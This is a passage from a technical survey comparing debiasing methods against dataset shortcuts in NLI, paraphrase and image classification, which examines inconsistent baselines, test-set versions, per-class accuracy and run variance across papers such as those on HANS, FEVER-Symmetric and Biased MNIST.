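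|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, overlap model (Clark and colleagues) | 62.4 | 69.2 | 6.8 | −0.7 |
| Reweighting, under-trained model (Utama and colleagues) | 61.5 | 68.6 | 7.1 | −3.1 |
| PoE, overlap model (Clark and colleagues) | 62.4 | 67.9 | 5.5 | −1.3 |
| PoE, overlap model (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 61.9 | 66.3 | 4.4 | −0.3 |
| PoE, under-trained model (Utama and colleagues) | 61.5 | 68.5 | 7.0 | −3.8 |
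| PoE, TinyBERT (Sanh and colleagues) | 62.4 | 68.8 | 6.3 | −3.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, overlap model (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 61.9 | 69.3 | 7.4 | −0.6 |

The baselines differ by less than a point, so copying scores changes the gains only slightly, but it does reverse one ranking. With reweighting, the hand-built model gains 7.7 points in the published table and the other model gains 7.1. When each method is compared with its own baseline, the hand-built model gains only 6.8 points and the other still gains 7.1.

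The claim of equal gains on HANS therefore holds, at least roughly. The two groups differ on MNLI, where the loss is at most 1.3 points for the hand-built models and at least 3.1 for the weak learners.

The tuning data and the main model affect the gains about as much as the choice of biased model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also selected the exponent of debiased focal loss on HANS itself, to match how earlier work had tuned its best method, and the score rose from 69.3% to 72.0%. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, a recurrent network trained with the same overlap model and PoE improved only from 50.6% to 53.7%.

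Training time is a smaller concern. Utama and colleagues trained ordinary BERT for three epochs and their PoE models for five, without reporting a five-epoch baseline. Their reweighted models gained just as much in three epochs, so the extra training probably explains little of the PoE models' gain.

### Two versions of FEVER-Symmetric

On FEVER-Symmetric, the baselines are much further apart.

| PoE with | Ordinary BERT | Debiased | Gain |
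|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-only model (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 56.5 | 66.3 | 9.8 |
| TinyBERT (Sanh and colleagues) | 55.1 | 60.0 | 4.8 |
| Under-trained model (Utama and colleagues) | 63.1 | 65.3 | 2.2 |

Utama and colleagues copied the claim-only model's score into their table but subtracted their own baseline of 63.1% from it, which reduced its gain from 9.8 points to 3.1. As a result, the known-bias method appears only about a point better than theirs.

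A gap of more than six points between ordinary BERT models is large for a difference in training. The papers more likely used different versions of the test set, although none of the three specifies a version. This would also explain why Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues list 61.6% for Schuster and colleagues' reweighting method while Utama and colleagues list 66.5%, though both credit the same paper. The paper that introduced the test set reported 58.3% for ordinary BERT, which is closer to the two lower baselines than to the highest. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues and Sanh and colleagues therefore probably used the first version, and Utama and colleagues the second. If so, the gain of 3.1 points comes from comparing scores on two different test sets.

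Raw gains on the two versions are not directly comparable either, because a higher baseline leaves less room to improve. The claim-only model removed 22% of the baseline's errors, TinyBERT 11% and the under-trained model 6%. The fairest comparison is between the first two, which probably share a test set, and there the known-bias method removed twice the share of errors. It also did better on in-distribution accuracy, which rose by half a point with the claim-only model and fell by 3.6 points with TinyBERT.

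Sanh and colleagues' table does not show this, because it lists the claim-only model's in-distribution accuracy as 84.5% instead of the original 86.5%. It also gives a third figure for the reweighting method, 57.5%, under the label PoE.

### What an average on HANS leaves out

Sanh and colleagues' table lists the same PoE model from Utama and colleagues at 86.1% on the entailed half of HANS and 55.2% on the other half. These average 70.7%, not 68.5%. The discrepancy comes from the original paper, whose appendix reports accuracy on six subsets of HANS. Averaging the subsets within each half gives exactly the 86.1% and 55.2%.

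For all six of the paper's debiased models, the HANS scores implied by the appendix are 0.5 to 2.2 points higher than those in the main table. For ordinary BERT, the two scores agree to within 0.1 points. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the tables may draw on different sets of runs. The discrepancy affects the comparison of weak learners, because TinyBERT's 68.8% is slightly better than the under-trained model's score in the main table but two points worse than that model's implied score in the appendix.

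Models with similar averages can also make very different mistakes. The table below uses scores from Sanh and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the scores on the two halves, and a model without errors would have 50% in that column.

| Training | Entailed | Not entailed | Average | Pairs labelled entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 98.1 | 26.7 | 62.4 | 86% |
| PoE, overlap model (Clark and colleagues) | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.9 | 47% |
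| PoE, under-trained model | 86.1 | 55.2 | 70.7 | 65% |
| PoE, TinyBERT | 81.1 | 56.4 | 68.8 | 62% |
| The same with added cross-entropy | 94.5 | 41.4 | 67.9 | 77% |

With the overlap model, BERT is no longer biased toward predicting entailment, whereas with either weak learner it keeps part of that bias. BERT scores 15 points higher with the overlap model than with TinyBERT on the non-entailed half, but one point lower on the average of both halves. Either method can therefore look better, depending on which figure a paper reports.

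The non-entailed half also contains three kinds of examples. The weak-learner methods did worst on the kind where the hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise, as in "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". Ordinary BERT got 7% to 10% of these right. PoE raised this to 42% with the under-trained model and 36% with TinyBERT, both below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Both methods reached about 74% on pairs that merely share their words.

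### Differences between runs

Sanh and colleagues trained each model six times with different random seeds. On the non-entailed half of HANS, the standard deviation was 6.2 points for ordinary BERT and 5.9 with PoE. The 30-point difference between their averages is far too large to be due to the seeds. But if scores are roughly normally distributed, picking the best of six runs of ordinary BERT would add about 8 points to its average score.

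The variation between runs can be even larger within a subset. With added cross-entropy, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs that share only words had a standard deviation of 20 points. Averages over the entailed and non-entailed halves are often steadier, because a run that predicts entailment less often gains accuracy on the non-entailed pairs but has an offsetting loss on the entailed ones. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.9 points for ordinary BERT on all of HANS and 0.6 for PoE, each over four runs.

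For PoE with an under-trained model, Xiong and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Suppose two methods both vary that much and each score averages five runs. The standard error of the difference is then

$$2.4\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}.$$

The 0.6-point lead of the under-trained model over the overlap model is well within this margin. Utama and colleagues averaged five runs but gave no standard deviations in their main table, so readers cannot check this directly. Clark and colleagues noticed high variance on HANS with BERT and suspected that their ensembles increased it.

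### PAWS and the choice of measure

The paraphrase results are a better-controlled comparison, because Utama and colleagues do not list the known-bias scores for QQP among those they copied. Their under-trained weak learner seems clearly better than the overlap model. With PoE, it raised the F1 score for non-paraphrases in PAWS from 17.6 to 69.4, while the overlap model raised it to 61.2.

F1 combines precision and recall for one class, so predicting that class more often can raise the score. About 69% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are non-paraphrases, and a model that always predicted "non-paraphrase" would have an F1 score of about 81 for that class, higher than any method in the table.

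The two F1 scores together contain enough information to estimate accuracy on each class. Let $F_d$ and $F_n$ be the scores for paraphrases and non-paraphrases, written as fractions, and let $E$ be the share of all pairs that the model gets wrong. The shares of correctly classified paraphrases and non-paraphrases are then

$$C_d = \frac{F_d}{2(1-F_d)}\,E, \qquad C_n = \frac{F_n}{2(1-F_n)}\,E, \qquad C_d + C_n + E = 1 .$$

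Solving for $E$ and dividing $C_d$ and $C_n$ by each class's share of the pairs gives these estimates:

| Training | F1, paraphrases | F1, non-paraphrases | Accuracy, paraphrases | Accuracy, non-paraphrases | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 48.7 | 17.6 | 96% | 10% | 53% |
| PoE, overlap model | 50.3 | 61.2 | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| PoE, under-trained model | 44.1 | 69.4 | 50% | 65% | 58% |
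| The same with annealing | 47.4 | 59.8 | 66% | 49% | 57% |

*Mind the Trade-off*, by the same researchers, reports the actual accuracies for the first two rows, and they are within about a point of these estimates.

The overlap model scores slightly higher on mean accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. The under-trained model has a higher F1 because it labels many more pairs as non-paraphrases, including about half of the real paraphrases. The overlap model reduced accuracy on paraphrases by about a quarter, although F1 on them rose slightly, from 48.7 to 50.3.

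The drawback of the under-trained weak learner is clearer on ordinary QQP data, where the F1 score for paraphrases fell from 87.9 to 84.3 with the overlap model and to 77.4 with the weak learner. Annealing raised the latter score to 80.7, but PAWS accuracy was then slightly lower than with the overlap model on both classes.

### Known bias that matches the test

Knowing a shortcut should help most on a test of that shortcut. This is easy to see in the paper on Mixed Capacity Ensembling (MCE), which tests every model on both MNLI Hard and HANS. In MCE, Clark and colleagues train a small and a large model together. The paper's known-bias model targets the cues in the hypothesis. The in-distribution column gives accuracy on the mismatched MNLI development set.

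| Training | MNLI Hard | HANS | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 75.62 | 61.04 | 84.28 |
| Hypothesis-only biased model | 79.78 | 62.23 | 76.90 |
| MCE | 77.58 | 64.43 | 83.28 |

The hypothesis-only model gained 4.2 points on its own shortcut and 1.2 on word overlap. MCE gained less on that shortcut but more on word overlap, and its in-distribution performance dropped much less. For HANS, Clark and colleagues list an upper bound of 67.9%, from a model trained to avoid word overlap. MCE achieves about half of that model's gain.

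The in-distribution scores cast some doubt on the hypothesis-only model's success. MNLI Hard contains about 4,400 of the 9,800 in-distribution pairs, so accuracy on the rest, where the hypothesis alone reveals the label, can be calculated from the table. Ordinary BERT gets about 91% of those right and MCE 88%, but the hypothesis-only model gets 75%. It does better where the shortcut is wrong than where it is right, which suggests that it learned to avoid the shortcut's answer. Clark and colleagues had tuned it on a development set with the same shift, which can favour this behaviour.

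Debiasing against hypothesis cues does not have to lower performance this much. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gained 1.7 points on their version of MNLI Hard using PoE with default settings, with no loss on the full development set. Their results also show that the gains carry over poorly. The table gives changes from ordinary BERT.

| Biased model used with PoE | MNLI Hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|
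| Hypothesis only | +1.7 | −1.5 |
| Word overlap | +0.4 | +4.4 |
| Both | +1.1 | +6.2 |

The 1.5-point loss on HANS is smaller than the standard deviation of ordinary BERT's scores, so it is weak evidence of harm. But someone who knows only about the hypothesis cues should not expect any help with word overlap.

Weak learners do not improve results on every test set either. With TinyBERT as the weak learner, the PoE model lost 0.4 points against its baseline on the matched part of the MNLI Hard test set, while the version with added cross-entropy gained 0.7. Sanh and colleagues observe that the latter version, at 77.6%, beats a PoE model with a hypothesis-only biased model, at 76.8%. On the mismatched part, the hypothesis-only approach is ahead, with 76.8% to their version's 76.4%. The gap there is wider when each model is compared with its own baseline, since the hypothesis-only approach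 gained 1.1 points and Sanh and colleagues' version lost 0.3.

### Transfer to other datasets

Researchers also test debiased models on other datasets for the same task, where the shortcuts may differ, to see whether debiasing helps beyond one shortcut. Utama and colleagues trained models on MNLI with confidence regularisation, using a known-bias model that targeted word overlap, and tested them on four NLI datasets without tuning for any of them.

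| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Overlap model | Under-trained model | The same with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | +1.2 | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| RTE | 63.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 58.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | +1.4 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

Both weak-learner versions outperformed ordinary training on every dataset, by about 1.1 points on average, compared with 0.4 for the overlap model. Utama and colleagues take this as evidence that addressing several shortcuts at once generalises better than targeting one. The pattern fits that explanation, but SICK accounts for most of the advantage of the version without annealing. The other differences are about a point or less, and the table has no standard deviations. Confidence regularisation is also the mildest of their three objectives, so PoE or reweighting might transfer differently.

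Two other papers tested transfer from SNLI, where cues in the hypothesis are a well-known problem. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a hypothesis-only model, and Sanh and colleagues used TinyBERT. Both adjusted the strength of debiasing on each target dataset's development data. The table shows changes relative to each paper's own ordinary BERT. AddOne tests whether adding an adjective preserves the truth of a sentence. SPR, FN+ and DPR are automatic conversions of data from other language tasks.

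| Test set | PoE, hypothesis-only model | PoE, TinyBERT | The same with added cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | +3.8 | +4.4 | +3.9 |
| SPR | +2.6 | +4.6 | +2.2 |
| FN+ | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| DPR | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| AddOne | +0.5 | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | +0.6 | −6.1 | −2.1 |
| SNLI Hard | +1.6 | −3.1 | +0.8 |

The known-bias method does better here, with an average gain of 1.4 points and no losses. With TinyBERT as the weak model, plain PoE lost 0.1 points on average, and PoE with added cross-entropy gained 0.9.

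Sanh and colleagues compare scores instead of gains, and report that their method matches or surpasses the earlier results on all but the last two datasets. But their ordinary BERT already scored higher than the earlier debiased model on FN+ (54.4% against 53.5%) and on DPR.

The two sets of transfer results do not contradict each other. In the first, the known-bias method targeted a single shortcut that the new datasets may not share. In the second, it targeted everything a model can learn from the hypothesis alone, which is a broad source of bias. How well known-bias methods transfer seems to depend on how much of the training set's bias they target.

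### Judging unknown-bias methods on shortcuts already found

All of the challenge sets above target shortcuts that researchers had already discovered. A method that claims to handle unknown bias could do well on them and still fail on a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

Clark and colleagues concede that their evaluation is imperfect, but they worry that it could underrate a good method. A challenge set removes only the shortcut its designers had in mind, so other shortcuts may still work on it, and a model that has learned to ignore those too would lose accuracy. They argue that a good result is still evidence that the method identified at least the targeted shortcut. This is sound, but the result is not evidence that the method identified any others.

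Utama and colleagues respond by keeping the challenge sets out of training and tuning, so their method does not benefit directly from what those sets reveal. They also offer the transfer results as a test that does not depend on any particular shortcut. Transfer is the better answer, but many differences between datasets affect the results, including how annotators applied the labels. So a gain on SICK does not show whether the model stopped using a shortcut, or which one.

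The known shortcuts are probably easier for these methods than the undiscovered ones, because researchers are more likely to notice simple shortcuts, such as negation and shared words, and weak learners are designed to capture simple patterns. Rajaee and colleagues ran a rare test of a less obvious shortcut, low word overlap, and the TinyBERT-based method did no better on it than ordinary training.

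Known-bias methods benefit even more directly from the same test sets, because their designers describe the shortcut that the set measures. A test on a shortcut that none of the methods targets would be harder for both known-bias and unknown-bias methods. MCE's HANS result comes closest to such a test, because the known-bias model it was compared with targeted a different shortcut and neither model's settings were tuned on HANS.

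### What a fair table must state

A table that compares known-bias and unknown-bias methods should give the following for every row:

- **The baseline.** This is an ordinary model with the same architecture, code and number of epochs. If the score comes from another paper, the baseline should come from that paper too.
- **The exact test set.** This includes the version, the split and, for sets such as MNLI Hard, the classifier that selected the examples.
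- **Accuracy on each class.** An average or an F1 score can come from very different errors, so readers need the accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs, or on paraphrases and non-paraphrases.
- **In-distribution accuracy.** It should come from the same trained model, since a gain of 7 points for a loss of 1 is a different result from a gain of 7 for a loss of 4.
- **The knowledge used.** The table should say what the biased model was designed to capture, whether the test targets the same thing, and which data the researchers used to choose settings.
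- **The number of runs and their standard deviation.**

The last requirement is hard to meet when two methods have similar scores. If each method has a standard deviation of 2.4 points across runs, a two-point difference equals two standard errors only with about 12 runs per method, and a one-point difference only with about 46.

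## Comparisons under a single protocol

When every score comes from the same code, architecture and tuning procedure, differences between papers can no longer explain a gain. Shrestha and colleagues ran such a comparison with an ordinary model and seven debiasing methods. Five of the methods receive shortcut labels during training:

- Group upweighting divides each example's loss by the size of its group.
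- Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group.
- RUBi trains a biased branch and uses its predictions to give more weight to examples that the shortcut does not solve. The original version read only the question in visual question answering, but here it reads the shortcut labels.
- LNL (Learning Not to Learn) penalises the main model when a second network can predict the shortcut from its internal features.
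- IRM looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every group.

The other two methods, Learning from Failure (LfF) and spectral decoupling, receive no shortcut labels. LfF trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one. Spectral decoupling adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \hat y-\gamma\rVert^2$ on the model's raw outputs $\hat y$, which is meant to stop the strongest features from crowding out the others during training.

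### Results on three datasets

The comparison uses CelebA, GQA-OOD and a new dataset, Biased MNIST. Each Biased MNIST image is a three-by-three grid with a handwritten digit in one cell. Seven properties are correlated with the digit: its colour and position, the background colour, the shape and colour of distracting objects, and the pattern and colour of a texture. Each property has ten possible values and takes the one associated with the digit in 70% of training images. In the test images, the properties are independent of the digit.

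The table gives accuracy averaged over groups, or over common and rare answers for GQA-OOD. For the known-bias methods, the Biased MNIST score is the mean of seven experiments, each with a different property labelled, and the GQA-OOD score is a mean over different definitions of the shortcut.

| Method | Shortcut labels in training | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
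| Group upweighting | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| LNL | Yes | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| IRM | Yes | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| LfF | No | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

On CelebA, which has only four groups, three known-bias methods gained 7 to 8 points. Spectral decoupling matched them on average without group labels in training, but on blond men, the rarest group, it scored 73.3%, compared with 80.0% for group DRO and 42.8% for ordinary training. Its $\gamma$ values came from the paper that introduced the method, which Shrestha and colleagues list among those that tuned on the test distribution. Knowledge of the shortcut may therefore have helped spectral decoupling through model selection.

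On Biased MNIST, all five known-bias methods scored lower on average than ordinary training, but the results depended on which property was labelled. RUBi scored 24.0% with labels for the digit's colour and 49.5% with labels for the distractors' colour. It beat ordinary training in four of the seven experiments, while LNL did so in two and group DRO and group upweighting in none.

### Labelled and hidden shortcuts

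Shrestha and colleagues checked which shortcuts a model still used by comparing its accuracy on images that fit a shortcut with its accuracy on images that did not. The table shows these gaps in percentage points, calculated from their detailed results and averaged over six of the seven properties. It leaves out digit position, which their network barely used.

| Method | Gap for the labelled shortcut | Gap for hidden shortcuts |
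|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 30.4 |
| Group upweighting | 3.7 | 33.7 |
| Group DRO | 22.1 | 33.1 |
| RUBi | 4.6 | 33.3 |
| LNL | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| IRM | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| LfF | – | 21.3 |
| Spectral decoupling | – | 33.0 |

Group upweighting and RUBi nearly removed reliance on the labelled shortcut, but reliance on the hidden ones stayed the same or rose slightly. LNL had small gaps for both kinds of shortcut, mainly because it did worse than the ordinary model on images that fit the shortcuts. Only LfF combined smaller gaps with much higher accuracy on images that break a shortcut, about 55% compared with 39% for ordinary training.

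How much a shortcut harms a model also depends on the model's architecture, even when the training data is the same. For digit position, the original convolutional network had gaps of only 2 to 9 points. Adding layers that give the network each pixel's coordinates raised these gaps to between 11 and 26 points.

### Labelling every shortcut

Labeling more shortcuts is a natural remedy. Shrestha and colleagues added labels one property at a time, starting with those that the ordinary model relied on most. Ordinary training scored 42.0% and LfF 56.6% however many properties were labeled, since neither uses the labels. Random guessing would score 10%.

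| Method | 1 labelled | 3 labelled | 5 labelled | 7 labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group upweighting | 21.5 | 12.6 | 38.8 | 44.0 |
| Group DRO | 25.2 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.6 |
| RUBi | 34.5 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| LNL | 44.1 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| IRM | 38.3 | 24.9 | 28.4 | 21.8 |

Knowing all the shortcuts did not help most methods, because each added property multiplies the number of possible groups by ten. With all seven properties labelled, there are far more groups than images, so Group DRO has to estimate the loss of groups that contain one image or none.

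Group upweighting recovers at the end, probably because its weights become nearly equal again. With 70% correlations, about two thirds of the images break at least two of the seven shortcuts. Nearly all of these are alone or almost alone in their groups, so they get similar weights, and training on them is close to ordinary training. With three properties labelled, the images that fit all three form groups of well over a thousand, while an image that breaks all three is often alone in its group. The roughly one fifth of images that break at least two of the three shortcuts therefore carry most of the total weight.

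On GQA-OOD, the result depends on how the researchers define the shortcut. Ordinary training scored 44.8%, LfF 45.1% and spectral decoupling 46.9%.

| Method | Common or rare answer (2 groups) | Answer type (115) | Answer (1,833) | Answer type and concept (133,328) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group upweighting | 43.3 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 24.2 |
| Group DRO | 46.9 | 10.8 | 28.6 | 19.4 |
| RUBi | 44.1 | 5.6 | – | 22.6 |
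| LNL | 42.9 | 32.4 | – | 10.7 |
| IRM | 47.2 | 40.4 | 35.8 | 33.8 |

With two groups, IRM had the best score in the whole comparison, and group DRO matched spectral decoupling. But those two groups divide the training data by the same distinction that the test measures. Every method scored lower with the finer group definitions, though not in proportion to the number of groups. Group DRO did worse with 115 groups than with 133,328, so what the groups represent matters as well as their number. One of the definitions uses the answer as the shortcut, which amounts to balancing the classes.

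### Tuning on different distributions

Shrestha and colleagues also tested how much each method depends on the distribution used for model selection. They weighted each group's validation accuracy by a power of its share $p_g$ of the data:

$$\text{Acc}(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\text{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, this is average accuracy on data like the training set. With $\alpha=0$, every group counts equally, and a negative $\alpha$ gives rare groups more weight. Applying the formula to the published CelebA test results shows how the choice of $\alpha$ affects which model looks best:

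| $\alpha$ | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 | 91.1 |
| 1 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| 0 | 80.3 | 88.5 |
| −1 | 47.0 | 81.1 |

A developer who selects on ordinary validation data would choose the ordinary model, which scores four points higher there, even though group DRO does far better on blond men.

The researchers trained nine versions of each method with different learning rates and weight decay, then selected one for each value of $\alpha$ from −1 to 2. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men varied most for group upweighting, group DRO and RUBi, the three known-bias methods that had worked best there. LNL and IRM were stable but did not improve on ordinary training. LfF's accuracy varied considerably on both blond men and the other groups.

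They could not reproduce LfF's published CelebA results either. With the default exponent of 0.7, LfF reached 86% on blond men but did poorly on the other groups. An exponent of 0.1 gave the best average over groups, 77.8%, which is below the average from ordinary training. *Just Train Twice* had found 0.5 best on the same dataset.

In the main comparison, the settings for all eight models were chosen by unbiased validation accuracy, so even LfF and spectral decoupling benefited from shortcut labels at that stage. On Biased MNIST, the search for settings used a single run with the distractors' shape as the labelled property, and those settings may not suit the experiments with other labels. The CelebA and GQA-OOD results come from one run each, so LfF's lead of 0.3 points on GQA-OOD is too small to show that it is better.

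Shrestha and colleagues recommend that the field focus on methods that don't use shortcut labels, but their results support a narrower conclusion. Labels helped when they defined a few groups that matched the test, and hurt when they covered only one of many shortcuts or split the data too finely. LfF's large gain on Biased MNIST shows that a method without labels can do better in such cases, but neither LfF nor spectral decoupling did so consistently.

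### Whether knowledge of one shortcut helps with others

*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested whether methods for one known shortcut transfer to others. It trained BERT on MNLI with three biased models. One used word-overlap features, another was a RoBERTa classifier that read only the hypothesis, and the third used only the lengths of the two sentences. The table gives changes from ordinary BERT, first with reweighting and then with a product of experts (PoE).

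| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Overlap model | Hypothesis-only model | Length model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | +5.4 / +7.2 | +1.9 / 0.0 | −6.9 / −4.3 |
| SNLI Hard | 72.2 | −1.3 / −0.8 | +0.4 / −0.4 | +0.4 / +0.1 |
| Misleading patterns in the hypothesis | 73.9 | −3.3 / −3.8 | +0.8 / −0.9 | +1.3 / −0.6 |
| Mismatched sentence lengths | 82.2 | +0.1 / −0.5 | −0.6 / −1.1 | +0.4 / +0.5 |
| Average of four other NLI datasets | 58.0 | −1.2 / −1.4 | −0.5 / −1.3 | −0.1 / −0.5 |
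| MNLI | 83.5 | +0.7 / −0.7 | +0.8 / −0.2 | −3.2 / −2.6 |

Only the overlap model produced a clear gain on its own target, and it lowered accuracy on both tests of hypothesis cues. The length model lowered HANS accuracy by several points. Debiasing against any of the three shortcuts also slightly reduced average accuracy on the other NLI datasets. The table has no standard deviations, so differences of about a point are uncertain.

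Combining the biased models was harder than Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' results with two biased models suggest. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the predictions of all three biased models by the main model's, accuracy on HANS fell to 61.5%, and when they multiplied the three sets of example weights, it fell to 54.6%. Training three separate debiased models and combining their predictions at test time worked much better, reaching 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MNLI. Part of that gain may come from using three models, since the comparison does not include an ensemble of three ordinary ones.

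The choice of pre-trained model had a larger effect than any of these methods. With ordinary training, RoBERTa-large scored 80.0% on HANS and 89.9% on MNLI. A debiasing gain measured on BERT-base is therefore weak evidence of how much a stronger model needs debiasing.

### Hand-built and weak biased models in the same code

Liu and colleagues tested only known-bias methods. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov reimplemented both known-bias and unknown-bias methods in one codebase and trained each model with five random seeds. They mainly asked whether debiasing removes a shortcut from a model's internal representations, but their accuracy scores can also be used to compare hand-built and weak biased models directly.

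The table covers BERT trained jointly with either a hand-built biased model or TinyBERT. The hand-built model used overlap features for MNLI and only the claim for FEVER. The HANS columns show accuracy on non-entailed pairs that merely share words and on non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise. The last column shows how easily the researchers could extract word overlap from the MNLI model.

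| Objective and biased model | HANS, shared words | HANS, continuous part | FEVER-Symmetric | Ease of extracting overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.9 | 6.5 | 56.0 | 3.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, hand-built | 67.4 | 28.4 | 62.1 | 4.0 |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 74.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 4.9 |
| PoE, hand-built | 65.3 | 17.4 | 61.9 | 4.0 |
| PoE, TinyBERT | 73.1 | 27.2 | 61.4 | 4.2 |

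TinyBERT did better than the overlap model on both kinds of HANS pair. Its lead on pairs that merely share words is uncertain, because the standard deviations there range from 5 to 10 points, but its lead on the other kind is too large to be chance. But the scores cover only non-entailed pairs, and a model can improve on those by predicting entailment less often.

When one group ran both methods on FEVER-Symmetric, the two biased models performed about equally. The claim-only model had appeared better in scores from separate papers, where it removed twice the share of errors.

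To measure ease of extraction, the researchers froze each trained model and fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to its representation of a sentence pair. The probe had to predict whether all the hypothesis words occurred in the premise. They then compared the number of bits needed to encode the correct answers with and without the representation:

$$C=\frac{|D|\log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}.$$

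Here $|D|$ is the number of examples, $K$ is the number of possible answers, and $L_{\text{online}}$ is the code length when the probe learns from the examples as it encodes them. A higher $C$ means the property is easier to extract.

All the debiased MNLI models had a higher $C$ for word overlap than ordinary BERT, whether the biased model was hand-built or weak. Increasing the strength of debiased focal loss made word overlap even easier to extract. On average, debiasing had little effect on how easily nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, could be extracted, so it did not simply make all information more accessible.

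Two methods with weak biased models were exceptions on SNLI, improving accuracy on HANS while making overlap harder to extract. The correlation between robustness and ease of extraction was positive in six of the seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, and −0.26 in the other, negation in MNLI. Each correlation uses only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant at the 5% level.

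The result rules out the simplest account of debiasing, in which the main model never learns the shortcut. It does not show that the model uses the shortcut, even though the shortcut is easy to extract, because a model may need to recognise word overlap in order to treat pairs with high overlap differently.

### When another shortcut takes over

In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) looked at predictions instead of representations. They built six datasets, each with two planted shortcuts, and debiased BERT against only one of the two. In their lexical inference task, a sentence such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". The targeted shortcut replaces "hate" with "like" or "love", depending on the label. The hidden shortcut adds an opening phrase to each sentence, and the two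 phrases match only when the label is entailment.

The table shows how often predictions agreed with the hidden shortcut, where 50% means no reliance on it. Each cell lists the results for ordinary training, reweighting, PoE and confidence regularisation, in that order. Accuracy is measured on test data that contains neither shortcut.

| Task | Agreement with the hidden shortcut | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
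| Compare two numbers | 53 / 59 / 60 / 59 | 95 / 94 / 94 / 86 |
| Compare two sums | 61 / 90 / 63 / 56 | 83 / 80 / 81 / 77 |
| Test divisibility of sums | 69 / 100 / 99 / 76 | 50 / 50 / 50 / 50 |
| Lexical inference | 75 / 100 / 100 / 83 | 68 / 67 / 70 / 67 |
| Logical inference | 64 / 90 / 75 / 63 | 100 / 100 / 94 / 99 |
| Commonsense inference | 73 / 100 / 100 / 65 | 50 / 51 / 51 / 50 |

Reweighting and PoE nearly eliminated reliance on the targeted shortcut but increased reliance on the hidden one in every task. BERT switched almost completely to the hidden shortcut on the divisibility and commonsense tasks, which it could not learn. Measuring only reliance on the targeted shortcut would have made this look like success. Confidence regularisation increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in three tasks and reduced it in the other three.

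When Ravichander and colleagues removed the hidden shortcut from the data, debiasing still did not make the difficult tasks learnable. Accuracy on the divisibility task stayed at 50%, and PoE raised accuracy on commonsense inference only from 50.3% to 52.8%. Debiasing succeeded most clearly on the task of comparing two numbers, where reweighting raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%. Ravichander and colleagues report that the conclusions about both shortcuts also hold for DeBERTa-large, a stronger language model.

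The shift to hidden shortcuts was much smaller on Biased MNIST, where gaps for hidden properties grew by only about three points. The effect is easy to see in Ravichander and colleagues' datasets because they contain two strong shortcuts and the task is often too hard. The researchers also gave their biased model the targeted shortcut directly. They argue that this shortcut can stand for everything a weak model captures, but they did not train a weak model. Such a model might avoid the shift by capturing both shortcuts, or cause it by capturing only the easier one.

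### Group labels in comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on images usually reports worst-group accuracy and distinguishes methods by the stage at which they use group labels. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) mark whether each of nine methods uses group labels in training and in validation. Their own method, neural classification trees (NCT), repeatedly sends misclassified training images to a "hard" branch with its own classifier. They choose its settings by its accuracy on the worst-performing inferred group.

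The other methods that do not use group labels during ordinary training differ in how they find the relevant examples. CnC infers groups from an ordinary model's errors and adjusts features by contrasting examples. ExMap clusters maps of the image regions that affect a prediction, while GEORGE clusters a model's internal features. DFR keeps an ordinary model's features and retrains its last layer on a balanced validation set.

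| Method | Labels in training | Labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | 90.7 | 89.3 |
| DFR | No | Yes | 92.1 | 86.9 |
| CnC | No | Yes | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Just Train Twice | No | Yes | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| ExMap | No | No | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| NCT | No | No | 88.0 | 86.1 |
| GEORGE | No | No | 76.2 | 53.7 |
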